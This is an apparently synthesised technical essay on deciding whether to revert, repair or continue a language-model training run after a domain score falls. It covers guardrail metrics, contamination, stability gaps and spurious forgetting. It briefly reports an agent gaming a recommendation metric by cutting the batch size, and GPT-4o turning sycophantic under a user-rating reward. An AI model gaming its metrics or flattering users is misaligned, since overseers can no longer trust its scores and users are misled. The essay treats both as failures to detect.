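The worst-domain method protects against this only if the developer looks at the largest fall from the starting model, which is 4 points in the invented run. It is easy to use the lowest score instead, but that rule would also approve the run, because the lowest score is for the use of software tools, which rose from 45 to 47.

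A Pareto comparison avoids weighing domains against each other. It counts one model as better than another only if the first does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. All six models in Marin's table lead on some test, so none is Pareto-better than another. A strict Pareto rule would have rejected Mantis, which Marin rightly preferred to Bison, because it scored lower than Bison on six of the 19 tests. Five of those drops were a point or less and the other was 2.9 points, while Mantis scored 13 points higher on the programming test HumanEval.

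How scores are combined matters less when the models' scores are far apart. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, uses the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores. For scores of 80, 80 and 40, the ordinary mean is 66.7 and the harmonic mean is 60. Across 26 models, the ordinary, geometric and harmonic means gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.995.

*FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial agents, removes each of its nine metrics in turn and ranks its 13 models again, a check any developer can copy. Five removals left the ranking unchanged, and the most disruptive one swapped only one pair of models. Marin's comparison fails this check because removing MATH changes the leader. Checkpoints from one run usually score closer together than models on a public leaderboard, so the choice of method is more likely to affect the result.

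### Why "revert if any domain falls" misfires

A developer might keep the domains separate and revert whenever any of them falls by a statistically significant amount. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $m$ domains is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m.$$

For ten domains this is 40 per cent, and for 20 it is 64 per cent. A developer following this rule with 20 domains would discard almost two thirds of harmless runs. In real suites, scores in different domains often move together, which lowers the figure but seldom removes the problem.

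The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so with ten domains each fall must be significant at the 0.5 per cent level. In the invented run, the paired error and the fluctuation between checkpoints gave the long-document score a combined standard error of 1.66 points. Only a fall of more than 4.3 points would now count, so the 4-point drop no longer triggers the rule.

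The correction reduces false alarms by making real damage harder to detect. Any rule based on statistical significance also favours poor tests, because a fall is less likely to be significant on a benchmark with fewer questions. On a very large benchmark, even a fall of a fifth of a point, which no user would notice, is significant and forces the developer to revert.

These faults all come from mistaking a failure to detect a drop for evidence that the model is unharmed. A significance test can show that a score fell, but for the domains it must protect, the developer needs positive evidence that any damage is small.

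### Success metrics and guardrails

Technology companies face the same problem when they test changes to their products. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old one on many measures. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses, which sorts the measures into four types.

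| Type | What the company must find | Correction for several metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Success metric | A significant improvement in at least one | Divide the false-positive rate by the number of success metrics |
| Guardrail metric | In every one, evidence that any fall is smaller than a fixed margin | None to the false-positive rate, but each test needs more statistical power |
| Deterioration metric | No significant fall in any | Divide the false-positive rate by the number of deterioration and quality tests |
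| Quality metric | No sign that the experiment itself was faulty | Same as for deterioration metrics |

The non-inferiority margin for a guardrail is the largest fall the company will accept, and the company sets it before the test. If the margin is $\epsilon$ and the true change is $\delta$, the test assumes that the damage is unacceptable, $\delta \le -\epsilon$, unless the data rule this out. The guardrail passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is above $-\epsilon$.

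Success metrics need a correction because a change only has to improve one of them to succeed. With five metrics, a useless change has five chances to pass by luck, so the company tests each at 1 per cent to keep the overall false positive rate at 5 per cent. Guardrails don't need this correction because a change must pass all of them. If a change does too much damage in one domain, that domain's test has a 5 per cent chance of missing it, however many other guardrails there are.

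Each added guardrail raises the chance of rejecting a good change, since the change must pass every one. If a harmless change has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 11 per cent of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the accepted risk of wrongly rejecting a good change, usually 20 per cent, by the number of guardrails plus one, where the extra one is for the success metrics as a group. With ten guardrails, each test needs enough data to pass a harmless change about 98 per cent of the time.

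They simulated a rule with five success metrics, five guardrails and a few further checks. When all the metrics were independent and the change was truly good, the rule approved it 26 per cent of the time without corrections and 32 per cent of the time with a correction only for false positives. With enough data for the full correction, it approved the change 86 per cent of the time. When the change had no benefit, all three versions approved it less than 5 per cent of the time.

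A developer could instead combine all the results into one overall score, but would then have to choose again between averages and ranks. Schultzberg and colleagues object that agreeing on such a score takes lengthy research, and that experimenters find a complicated one hard to interpret. Under their rule, developers must still judge which metrics to protect and by how much, but they record each judgement separately.

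### The rule applied to the invented run

Product experiments compare groups of users rather than answers to benchmark questions, but the same reasoning applies to any valid tests with known error rates. The developer of the invented run can use the average of mathematics and reasoning as the single success metric and the other eight domains as guardrails. In this example, each guardrail has a margin of 3 points, and every domain has a standard error of 1.66 points.

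The success metric rose by 3 points. If the errors in the two domains are unrelated, the average has a standard error of 1.2 and the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit is a gain of about 1.1 points, so the run passes. Neither domain would have passed on its own after correcting for two success metrics, which is another reason to group related tests. The guardrail results are as follows.

| Domains | Change (points) | Lower limit | Within the 3-point margin? |
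|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, science, following instructions, software tools | +2 | −0.7 | Yes |
| General knowledge, other languages, honesty | +1 | −1.7 | Yes |
| Long documents | −4 | −6.7 | No |

The run fails because of long documents, even though the corrected significance test did not confirm a fall there. The developer now has to show that any loss is small, instead of having to prove a loss as under the old rule, and the data are consistent with a loss of almost 7 points. The developer should therefore not adopt the model as it stands, but this result does not settle whether to revert or repair it.

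The rule has a serious weakness with tests of this size, because a domain whose true score has not changed would pass a 3-point margin only 56 per cent of the time. If the eight guardrails were independent, a run that changed none of their true scores would pass all eight only about 1 per cent of the time. The seven domains passed comfortably only because their measured scores had risen.

For an 80 per cent chance of approving a good run, the margin has to satisfy

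$$\epsilon \ge (z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/(G+1)}) \times \text{SE} = (1.645 + 2.01) \times 1.66 \approx 6.1 \text{ points},$$

where $G = 8$ is the number of guardrails, $\alpha$ is 5 per cent and $\beta$ is 20 per cent. A developer who insists on 3 points needs better measurements. Averaging over five late checkpoints and using about 1,900 questions per domain would be enough, if the fluctuations between checkpoints are independent.

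The loss users can tolerate should determine the margin, and the margin should determine the number of questions. A company that sells a contract-reading tool might accept a loss of 1 point on long documents and 5 in chemistry. Basing the margin on the size of a small benchmark instead would allow a loss of 6 points in both domains, more than the company would accept in either. Schultzberg and colleagues also run deterioration tests on their guardrails, partly to catch real damage that too generous a margin would let through.

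Hugging Face follows a looser version of the same idea. It treats a change as safe to adopt if it improves the target abilities, or brings another benefit such as lower memory use, without hurting performance beyond "acceptable limits". To make this a decision rule, a developer has to put numbers on those limits before the run. The rule should also specify the checkpoint to compare with, the tests and their settings, the quality checks, and who decides when a result is unclear. The quality checks could include scoring a checkpoint twice and counting the replies that the marking script could not read.

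### Guardrails inside an automated loop

A program can apply the same kind of rule automatically. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a keep-or-revert loop at Google in which AI agents improve a recommendation model. The loop keeps a change only if the main metric beats the current best by more than a set amount and the auxiliary metrics stay above their thresholds.

The agents completed 41 experiments in about two days and raised the main metric, which measures how well the model ranks items, from 0.48 to 0.58. When the winning model was tested on live users, whose responses the search had not used, Google's measure of user satisfaction rose by 3.8 per cent.

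In a separate session, an agent found it could raise the scores by cutting the batch size from about 8,000 examples to 1,000. The model learns by picking the right item out of those in its batch, so a smaller batch makes the task easier without improving the model. People noticed and reversed the change. Guardrails cannot be relied on to catch this, because auxiliary metrics that depend on the same batch are likely to rise with the main one, so a useful guardrail has to measure performance differently.

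Small losses can also add up in a loop. If the system compares each new version with the previous one and allows a 1-point drop, ten accepted changes can lower a score by 10 points without breaking the rule. Comparing every guardrail score with that of a fixed starting version prevents this.

### A failure that no test covered

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after the update did well in tests and in a trial with users. The update made the model sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or relied heavily on the model for emotional support.

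The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

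Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of chat, personality, and abilities such as mathematics and coding. It also ran safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small share of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and the internal testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

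None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models discourage it and the company had researchers working on related problems. The company trusted the positive numbers over the testers' unease and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had realized that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

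A guardrail rule would very likely have approved this update, because the success metrics rose and the behaviour that got worse was not among the guardrail metrics. OpenAI's user trials also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of their measures, and ratings of that kind had just become a training reward. A model trained to please users should do well in such a trial whether or not its answers are good for them.

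OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release, as safety problems already could, even when the user trial looked good.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

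Both accounts are good evidence of how the failure happened, since OpenAI had little reason to invent its own mistakes. But they appeared within days of the rollback, so they describe plans and can't show whether the new process works. The sycophancy tests address a fault that OpenAI already knows about. The next unexpected fault will probably have no test either, so the promise to let testers' doubts delay a release is more important in that case.

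Hugging Face had a smaller failure of the same kind. An early SmolLM3 chat model scored well, but when the developers asked it to speak like a pirate, it did not. They found that a bug had removed the custom instructions from every training example. Fixing the bug had no effect on the benchmark scores, so the suite could not have detected it.

A developer can account for such findings in the written rule. For example, if two testers independently report the same unexplained change, the rule could require the release to wait until somebody has built a test for it and run it on both versions. Schultzberg and colleagues similarly argue that leaving a metric out of an experiment because it would need too much data only makes the risk harder to manage if the metric will influence the decision anyway.

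### What a suite costs and how it decays

Adding a test after every surprise makes a suite larger and slower. Testing already takes much of the time after pretraining, because reasoning models write long answers. For one fine-tuning stage of OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained four versions in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

They save effort by using two suites. The one for small experimental models takes less work to run and measures the loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. The full suite is for the main run. A developer can divide the work similarly during a run by checking a few fast tests at every checkpoint and running the whole suite only before a decision, when the guardrails still need their full number of questions.

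Tests also become less useful as models improve. On SciQ, a set of science questions in the OLMo 3 suite, 11 of the 12 larger models in the comparison score between 93 and 97 per cent, leaving little room to show progress. When scores come close to the share of questions with correct labels, further gains may only reflect agreement with the wrong labels. A test can also be too hard to reveal much damage. Nine of the 12 models score below 5 per cent on a set of competition programming problems in the same suite, so that set could hardly show a decline in coding.

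Held-out tests become less reliable with use. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists GSM8K among the tests its developers held out, but it was one of the mathematics tests they consulted while developing OLMo 3. BBH and MMLU-Pro were held out for both models, but the developers had already seen OLMo 2's results on them, so even these tests were no longer completely fresh when work on OLMo 3 began.

Replacing a worn-out test breaks the comparison with earlier models. The developer can preserve it by running both the old and new tests on at least one saved checkpoint before retiring the old one. The developer also needs to revise the margins at the same time, because a 3-point drop on a hard new test may mean more or less damage than the same drop on the old one.

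## Finding out why a score fell in one domain

In the invented run, the long-document score fell from 68 to 64 per cent, and the guardrail rule forbids adopting the model as it stands. The developer's next step depends on why the score fell. If the marking script misread some answers, the developer only has to fix the script, but that will not help if the model can no longer use long documents.

The checks for the six most likely causes range from reading stored answers, which takes minutes, to extra training, which can take days, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

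| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Compare the two checkpoints question by question | The fall is smaller than the noise floor |
| A fault or change in the test | Score the old checkpoint again, read the failed answers and try a second prompt format | The old checkpoint also scores lower now, or the fall shrinks in the other format |
| Contaminated or badly shuffled data | Search the training files for test questions, and compare training loss with validation loss | Test questions turn up, or only the training loss shifts |
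| A temporary dip | Score later checkpoints, or train a little longer | The score returns with no change to the data |
| Knowledge present but not accessed | Train a copy briefly on old examples and test it on others | The score returns quickly |
| Real loss | The same brief training | The score stays low |

A run can have several of these problems at once, so finding one cause does not prove that it explains the whole fall.

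### Chance, one question at a time

The developer has already made the first check, which showed that the drop exceeds the noise floor if 50 answers changed. The later checks can also use the list of changed answers, which contains 35 questions that only the old checkpoint got right and 15 that only the new one got right.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure forgetting with these two counts instead of the average score, because remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another. On multiple-choice tests, they also correct for lucky guesses. If a model scores $a$ on questions with $k$ options and guesses evenly whenever it does not know, a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of its answers are right by luck. The share of questions that should go from right to wrong by luck alone is then

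$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

If the long-document test has four options per question, the formula gives 0.038, or about 19 of the 500 questions. Subtracting those from the 35 that went from right to wrong leaves 16 as forgetting beyond luck. But the formula also predicts 19 changes from wrong to right, and only 15 occurred. It assumes that the two checkpoints guess independently, whereas two versions of one model often make the same guess, so the correction probably removes too much here.

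### Faults in the test

Next, the developer should score the old checkpoint again with the current software. If it no longer gets 68 per cent, something in the test has changed, such as the prompt, a decoding setting or the marking script. If it still gets 68, the developer can read the 35 newly failed answers and count how many are wrong, how many are right but in a format the script can't read, and how many stop halfway. On a long-document test, the developer should also check that the software passes the whole document to the model.

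Harmon and colleagues found unreadable answers when they tested models given extra training on code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model may reply and then write code, often with the answer somewhere inside it. Putting a few example answers in the prompt reduced the problem.

A result below the guessing level is another clue to why a score fell. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematical problems. At the higher of two learning rates, its score fell from 84 to 9 per cent on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and from 74 to 12 per cent on HellaSwag, which has four options. At a quarter of that rate, it scored 79 and 72 per cent. Random guessing would score about 50 and 25 per cent, so the scores at the higher rate suggest that the model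 mostly failed to give an answer the scoring script could read. They are therefore poor evidence of how much it had forgotten, although the researchers call the drop catastrophic forgetting.

Some formatting failures are real faults in the model rather than flaws in the test. If the model ignores a clear request for a one-word answer, users will have the same trouble, and the developer has found that the model got worse at following instructions, not that it lost knowledge.

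### The Marin 32B cooldown

Marin got its first clue to a problem in its 32-billion-parameter model from a second prompt format. The team had trained the model to step 160,000 and then produced Bison with a 32,000-step cooldown on about 1.07 trillion tokens. About 70 per cent of the cooldown data was the same web text as before, and the rest was higher-quality material, including mathematics from a collection called Dolmino.

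Bison did well on most tests, but it scored only 54.7 per cent on GSM8K with the standard prompt in LM Eval Harness, a widely used testing program. That was about 22 points below OLMo 2, the weakest of the other models in the comparison. The score looked much more reasonable with prompts in the style of OLMES, another testing system. The team became suspicious because the prompt made such a large difference.

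The cause was test questions in the training data. Dolmino included a file, test.json, with questions from the GSM8K test. The team had changed its data preparation to drop that file, but the cooldown used an old copy, processed before the change, that was still on the computing cluster.

Training on test questions lowered the score here, although it would normally be expected to raise it. The score fell because the two copies of the questions had different formats. In the original GSM8K, each calculation in a worked solution carries a tag, as in "16−8=<<16−8=8>>8". The Dolmino copies have no tags. Bison had learned the solutions without tags, so it assigned a very low probability to the tagged text in the standard prompt and did much worse than on the same questions without tags.

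The team found a second fault in the same cooldown. Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the validation loss did not change. A shift like this normally follows a change in the data mix, but nobody had changed the mix. Since the validation loss was steady, the team concluded that poor shuffling had made the later training data different from the earlier data.

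To avoid storing a huge list of positions, Marin's software calculated which piece of data to read at position $x$ from

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the number of pieces and $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. If $a$ and $N$ have no common factor, the formula reads every piece exactly once. But the order can be far from random. With $a = 3$ and a million pieces, the run reads every third piece from one end of the data to the other, then makes two more passes for the rest. Similar documents that are close together in the data stay close together in training.

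The team produced Mantis by rerunning the cooldown from step 160,000. They kept the learning-rate schedule but replaced the Dolmino mathematics with data from a collection called MegaMath. They also switched to a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary digits of each position into two halves and mixes them several times, so that neighbouring pieces end up far apart. Around step 174,000, they added educational Python code.

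| Test | Bison (%) | Mantis (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 69.1 | +14.4 |
| MATH | 10.4 | 15.3 | +4.9 |
| HumanEval | 29.3 | 42.7 | +13.4 |
| WSC | 82.4 | 79.5 | −2.9 |
| **Average of 19 tests** | **63.0** | **65.2** | **+2.2** |

The new cooldown was clearly better, and the jump in training loss did not come back. But the contamination explains only part of the weakness in mathematics. Mantis is still about 7 points below OLMo 2 on GSM8K. Bison was also weak on MATH, where the team had no reason to suspect contamination, and the team acknowledges that Marin's poor mathematics results may have other causes. Because the team changed the shuffle, the mathematics data and the code data in one restart, the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

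A developer who watched only WSC and reverted whenever it fell would have rejected Mantis. WSC tests whether a model can work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Bison answered 225 of its 273 questions correctly and Mantis answered 217. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95 per cent interval for the change of −9.5 to +3.7 points, which includes zero. A question-by-question comparison would exclude zero only if 16 or fewer answers had changed. This was also the largest fall among 19 tests, and the worst of many results is likely to look bad partly by luck. The developer therefore had no good reason to look for a cause of the fall on WSC, whereas the GSM8K result was far outside the range expected from noise.

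### Looking for contamination

Marin's case shows why a developer must search the files the run actually read. The preparation script was already correct, so a developer would have found nothing by checking it.

A search for exact copies also misses reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, a 2026 paper, calls this soft contamination extremely hard to detect. It may not come from a leak, since people working independently will write some school mathematics problems that are nearly the same.

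Another check is to write new questions of the same kind. Researchers at Scale Labs wrote a set called GSM1k to match GSM8K. Many models scored about the same on both sets, but others did better on GSM8K, a sign that they had partly memorised it. Many of the most overfitted models could still solve new problems.

Testing both checkpoints on new questions can also show why a score fell. Suppose the starting model in the invented run had memorised the answers to 20 long-document questions, and the new training erased those answers. The score would fall by 4 points even though the model could use long documents as well as before. The two checkpoints would score about the same on new questions.

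Contamination may affect written answers differently from multiple-choice ones. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice tests. GSM8K requires a written answer, and Marin's result is one example of contamination lowering the score.

### Temporary dips and the stability gap

If the test and the data are sound, the drop may be temporary. When training moves to new data, performance can fall and then recover, which is called the stability gap.

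Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, observed a temporary drop when they continued to pretrain OpenLLaMA, a three-billion-parameter model, on 50 billion tokens of medical text. They measured its average score on four medical tests every 5 billion tokens. The score fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and rose above its starting level. A developer who reverted the run at the first measurement could have wrongly concluded that training on medical text makes a model worse at medicine.

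The model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles about medical terms improved throughout, so it was apparently learning medicine even as its medical scores fell. A model with 1.1 billion parameters had the same dip in medicine. When the researchers trained a 410-million-parameter model on general web text instead, its common-sense scores also fell before they rose.

Guo and colleagues adapt an explanation from earlier work on image models. It divides each update, or gradient, into two parts:

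$$g = \alpha\, g_{\text{plasticity}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{stability}}.$$

The first part, plasticity, fits the new data, and the second, stability, preserves old abilities. At the start, the plasticity part is large because the model makes many errors on the new data, and the stability part is small because the model still performs well on old tasks. The updates therefore damage old abilities. As errors on old tasks increase, the stability part grows, while the plasticity part shrinks because the model has adapted to the new data. The two parts come into balance and performance recovers.

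To apply this to medicine, the researchers assume that a medical score depends on both medical knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and that early training damages only the second. Perplexity improved steadily, which fits this account, as does a similar dip in OpenLLaMA's common-sense scores during the medical training. Their third piece of evidence is weaker. At first, the weights in the bottom layers changed more than 1.35 times as much, relative to their size, as those in the top layers, where earlier research places task-specific knowledge. This shows where the weights changed, but not that the model got worse at following instructions.

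A score can dip even when training includes all the old data. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn, including all the data from earlier tasks at each stage. Accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply whenever a new task began. They attribute this to the path of ordinary training, which passes through worse weights before reaching ones that suit all the tasks. Other research suggests that a better path usually exists, but their attempts to steer training along one brought no clear and consistent benefit.

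The developer can test for a temporary dip by scoring more checkpoints. A V-shaped curve that began when the data changed suggests a stability gap. Sharp temporary falls also happen in larger runs. The K2 Team saw a 28-point fall on MMLU-Pro that had reversed by the next evaluation, though a recovery alone does not identify the cause. In the invented run, the long-document scores show no upward trend over the last five checkpoints, so the developer has no evidence that they are recovering.

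Waiting longer may not help. Hess and colleagues cite work by Caccia and others in which models did not always recover from the abrupt forgetting that followed a change of task.

### Knowledge the model no longer uses

Even if a score stays low, the model may not have lost the knowledge. In spurious forgetting, the score on an old task falls although the underlying knowledge is still stored and recoverable. Zheng and colleagues introduced the term and tested for the effect with invented facts, so that they knew exactly what their model had learned and when.

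The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. In Task 0, the model learned to answer questions about people in that group. In Task 1, it learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

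The researchers then ran a recovery test. They took checkpoints from throughout training, fine-tuned each for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. Because one fictional person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, this brief training could help the model relearn how to answer such questions but could not supply the missing facts.

Accuracy in the recovery test stayed near 100 per cent through the first 150 steps of Task 1 and ended at 96 per cent. Without recovery training, accuracy on Task 0 ended at about 20 per cent. In the recovery test, an answer counts as correct only if every word is right, while the ordinary score is the probability the model gives to the answer's first token. That difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points.

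Zheng and colleagues conclude that Task 1 had mostly disrupted "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The effect was weak when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, and it appeared at different steps with different learning rates, so developers can't assume it will appear at 150 steps in other runs.

They also report that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed how it described its own identity cut its score on a safety test from 100 per cent to zero. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99 per cent. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge, because refusing harmful requests is a general habit that the model might have relearned from ten examples.

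The same difficulty applies to most of the domains a developer tests. A recovery test on half the old examples works for unrelated facts because a model cannot learn one half from the other. But training on half of a set of long-document questions may teach a model to answer the rest, even if it had lost the skill completely.

### How forgotten facts can return without old data

In the recovery test, the researchers gave the model old examples. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that old facts can return even when the model trains only on new ones.

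Their model learned two sets of biographies, A and B. The answers in A came from one half of the possible cities, employers and so on, and those in B came from the other half. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the facts in A went through three phases:

1. **Collapse:** it fell quickly, before the model had learned the new facts.
2. **Recovery:** it partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although nothing from A appeared in the training data.
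3. **Erosion:** it then declined slowly and did not return.

When the new answers came from both halves instead, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start, with no collapse.

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model in which each fact has a key, the internal pattern that stands for the question. Each key combines a part $\mu$ that all facts share with a part $e_i$ of its own:

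$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

Because of the shared part, training on a new fact also moves the internal states of the old ones. If $h_a$ is the state for an old fact and $\bar\delta_B$ is the average error on the new facts, then early in training

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together. Suppose the model gives the correct old answer, Boston, a score of 5, another old answer, Denver, a score of 3, and a new answer, Oslo, a score of 1. This movement adds 6 to the score of every new answer. Oslo now has the highest score, 7, but Boston still scores higher than Denver. The model has kept the fact, and subtracting the 6 points would make Boston the top answer again.

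Language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal state to a fixed size, so when the shared movement grows, the part that identifies each fact shrinks. This does not matter at first, but the model eventually needs those parts to tell the new facts apart. Training then reduces the shared movement, and the old facts become readable again. But small changes specific to each fact keep building up, and they cause the slow erosion.

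The researchers checked the explanation in their biography model by subtracting the average change in the old facts' answer scores. This removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. The number of steps to the lowest point varied threefold across learning rates and batch sizes, but the model had learned nearly the same share of the new facts by then. Progress on the new task is therefore a better guide than the number of steps for a developer waiting for a recovery.

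They then trained OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on randomly chosen facts about invented people in one experiment and on who makes certain real products in another. Its recall of facts it already knew collapsed in both experiments but recovered only in the one with invented people. The researchers' explanation is that the type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the shared movement remains useful and training never reverses it.

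A score that never rebounds does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Most of the old facts were still in the model even when recall did not return on its own. When the researchers removed the single strongest direction from each weight update, recall largely recovered in both experiments, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Palit and colleagues call their simple model deliberately extreme and expect weaker recovery on real data. They also studied only one pretrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning data has many regularities, so it probably resembles the product facts more than the random ones. A developer should not count on lost scores recovering on their own.

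### Recognising real loss

The studies of dips and spurious forgetting mostly used small models, and the cleanest results concern invented facts, such as birthdays. They show that a large fall can be reversible, but not how often this happens in a run with hundreds of billions of parameters and mixed data, or whether a skill such as using long documents behaves the same way as those facts.

Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in models that people actually use, testing almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, though one mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, forgot a lot in many areas. Larger models tended to forget less. After instruction tuning, forgetting was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. These figures may overstate the real loss, because the measure also counts knowledge that the model still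 has but fails to use.

Real loss becomes the more likely explanation as more of these signs appear:

- The fall is about as large with different prompt formats and on newly written questions.
- Scores decline slowly over many checkpoints. A collapse across a whole domain within a few steps is more typical of lost access.
- The model fails the same questions on repeated attempts and in different wordings.
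- Brief training on old examples fails to restore the score, or restores less of it at each later checkpoint.

Real loss can also begin before a score falls. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that accuracy and forgetting are different, since a model can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in performance. An average can also hide losses behind gains. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped improving after roughly 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the number of questions it had once solved and now failed kept rising. When the researchers rechecked training questions that the model had earlier answered correctly on every attempt, it failed at least once in 269 of 1,275 checks, or about 21 per cent. Some of these failures must be luck, since a model that solves a question 95 per cent of the time will get it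 right 16 times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time.

In the invented run, the developer can test for real loss by training a copy of the new model on, say, 200 long-document examples from its earlier training data. These must not include benchmark questions, which would contaminate the test. The developer should also train a checkpoint from before the model first learned to use long documents on the same 200 examples, to see whether they remind the model of the skill or teach it afresh. If the new model rises from 64 to 68 per cent while the early checkpoint rises only from 40 to 42, the examples teach little by themselves, so the new model had probably kept most of the skill. If the early checkpoint jumps to 65, the examples are enough to teach the skill from scratch, and the developer cannot use the test to distinguish lost access from real loss. If the new model stays at 64, real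 loss is the most likely explanation, although the work on OLMo 2 suggests that some of the knowledge may still be there.

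## Deciding whether to revert, repair or continue

Under the guardrail rule, the developer of the invented run can't adopt the new model as it stands, but doesn't have to revert to the starting checkpoint. The developer can also continue training to see whether the long-document score recovers, or repair the new model. The best choice depends on the downsides of each option, how likely the drop is to last and how well the developer understands its cause.

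Withdrawing a model from users is a separate decision from reverting a training run. A developer who reverts a run stops training from the newer weights. When OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o for users, it could still keep the withdrawn weights and continue working with them.

### What reverting costs

Of the resources a restart uses, compute is the easiest to measure. Restarting SmolLM3 and searching for the fault together took a sixth as much processor time as the main run, and Hugging Face advises developers to budget for surprises.

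Reverting also discards whatever the model gained in other domains. In the invented run, this includes the 3-point gain in mathematics and reasoning, which was the purpose of the run. Another run might recover the gain, but it would take more compute, and a different seed could give a different result.

A third drawback of reverting is that the developer never finds out how the abandoned stretch would have ended. If the K2 Team had reverted as soon as its model's MMLU-Pro score briefly fell, it might have gone on believing that the training data was harmful. Marin's team had begun to suspect its method of shuffling data, but became more confident only when the training loss shifted near the end of the cooldown that produced Bison. Developers can lose less information by saving the failed checkpoint, its logs and its answers to every question before they revert.

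### What reverting can fail to fix

Reverting helps only if the checkpoint was saved before the fault began, and a fault can begin long before it has a visible effect. Bekman and Foreman's *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (2024), a practical guide with examples from many runs, notes that the data just before a sudden jump in the loss usually looks normal. The problem often starts many steps earlier, so the last checkpoint before the jump may already be affected.

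The training recipe may also produce the same fault again. Before training BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter open model, its developers tried repeatedly to train a version with 104 billion parameters. In some of these attempts, training progressed a little after each restart before the loss climbed again, and repeated restarts did not solve the problem. Bekman and Foreman think the main causes were a number format with too narrow a range and a lot of junk in the data. For the larger model, the developers changed the number format, cleaned the data and added a normalisation step. That model's loss jumped only once and recovered within 200 steps. The developers made all these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

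Sometimes a restart works even though nobody knows the cause of the problem. The developers of PaLM, a large Google model, saw dozens of loss spikes at irregular intervals. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) reports that they went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the batches that might have caused the spikes. This makes sense if a spike occurs only when particular data meets a particular state of the weights, since skipping the data prevents that combination.

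### Comparing expected losses

A developer can compare the options by giving every outcome a cost in one common unit, such as thousands of pounds. Suppose the drop has a probability of 0.4 of lasting, and a lasting drop would cost 10. Reverting loses gains worth 6 and compute worth 3. A repair costs 2 and removes 70 per cent of any lasting damage. The expected losses are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{continue} &= 0.4 \times 10 = 4,\\
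\text{revert} &= 6 + 3 = 9,\\
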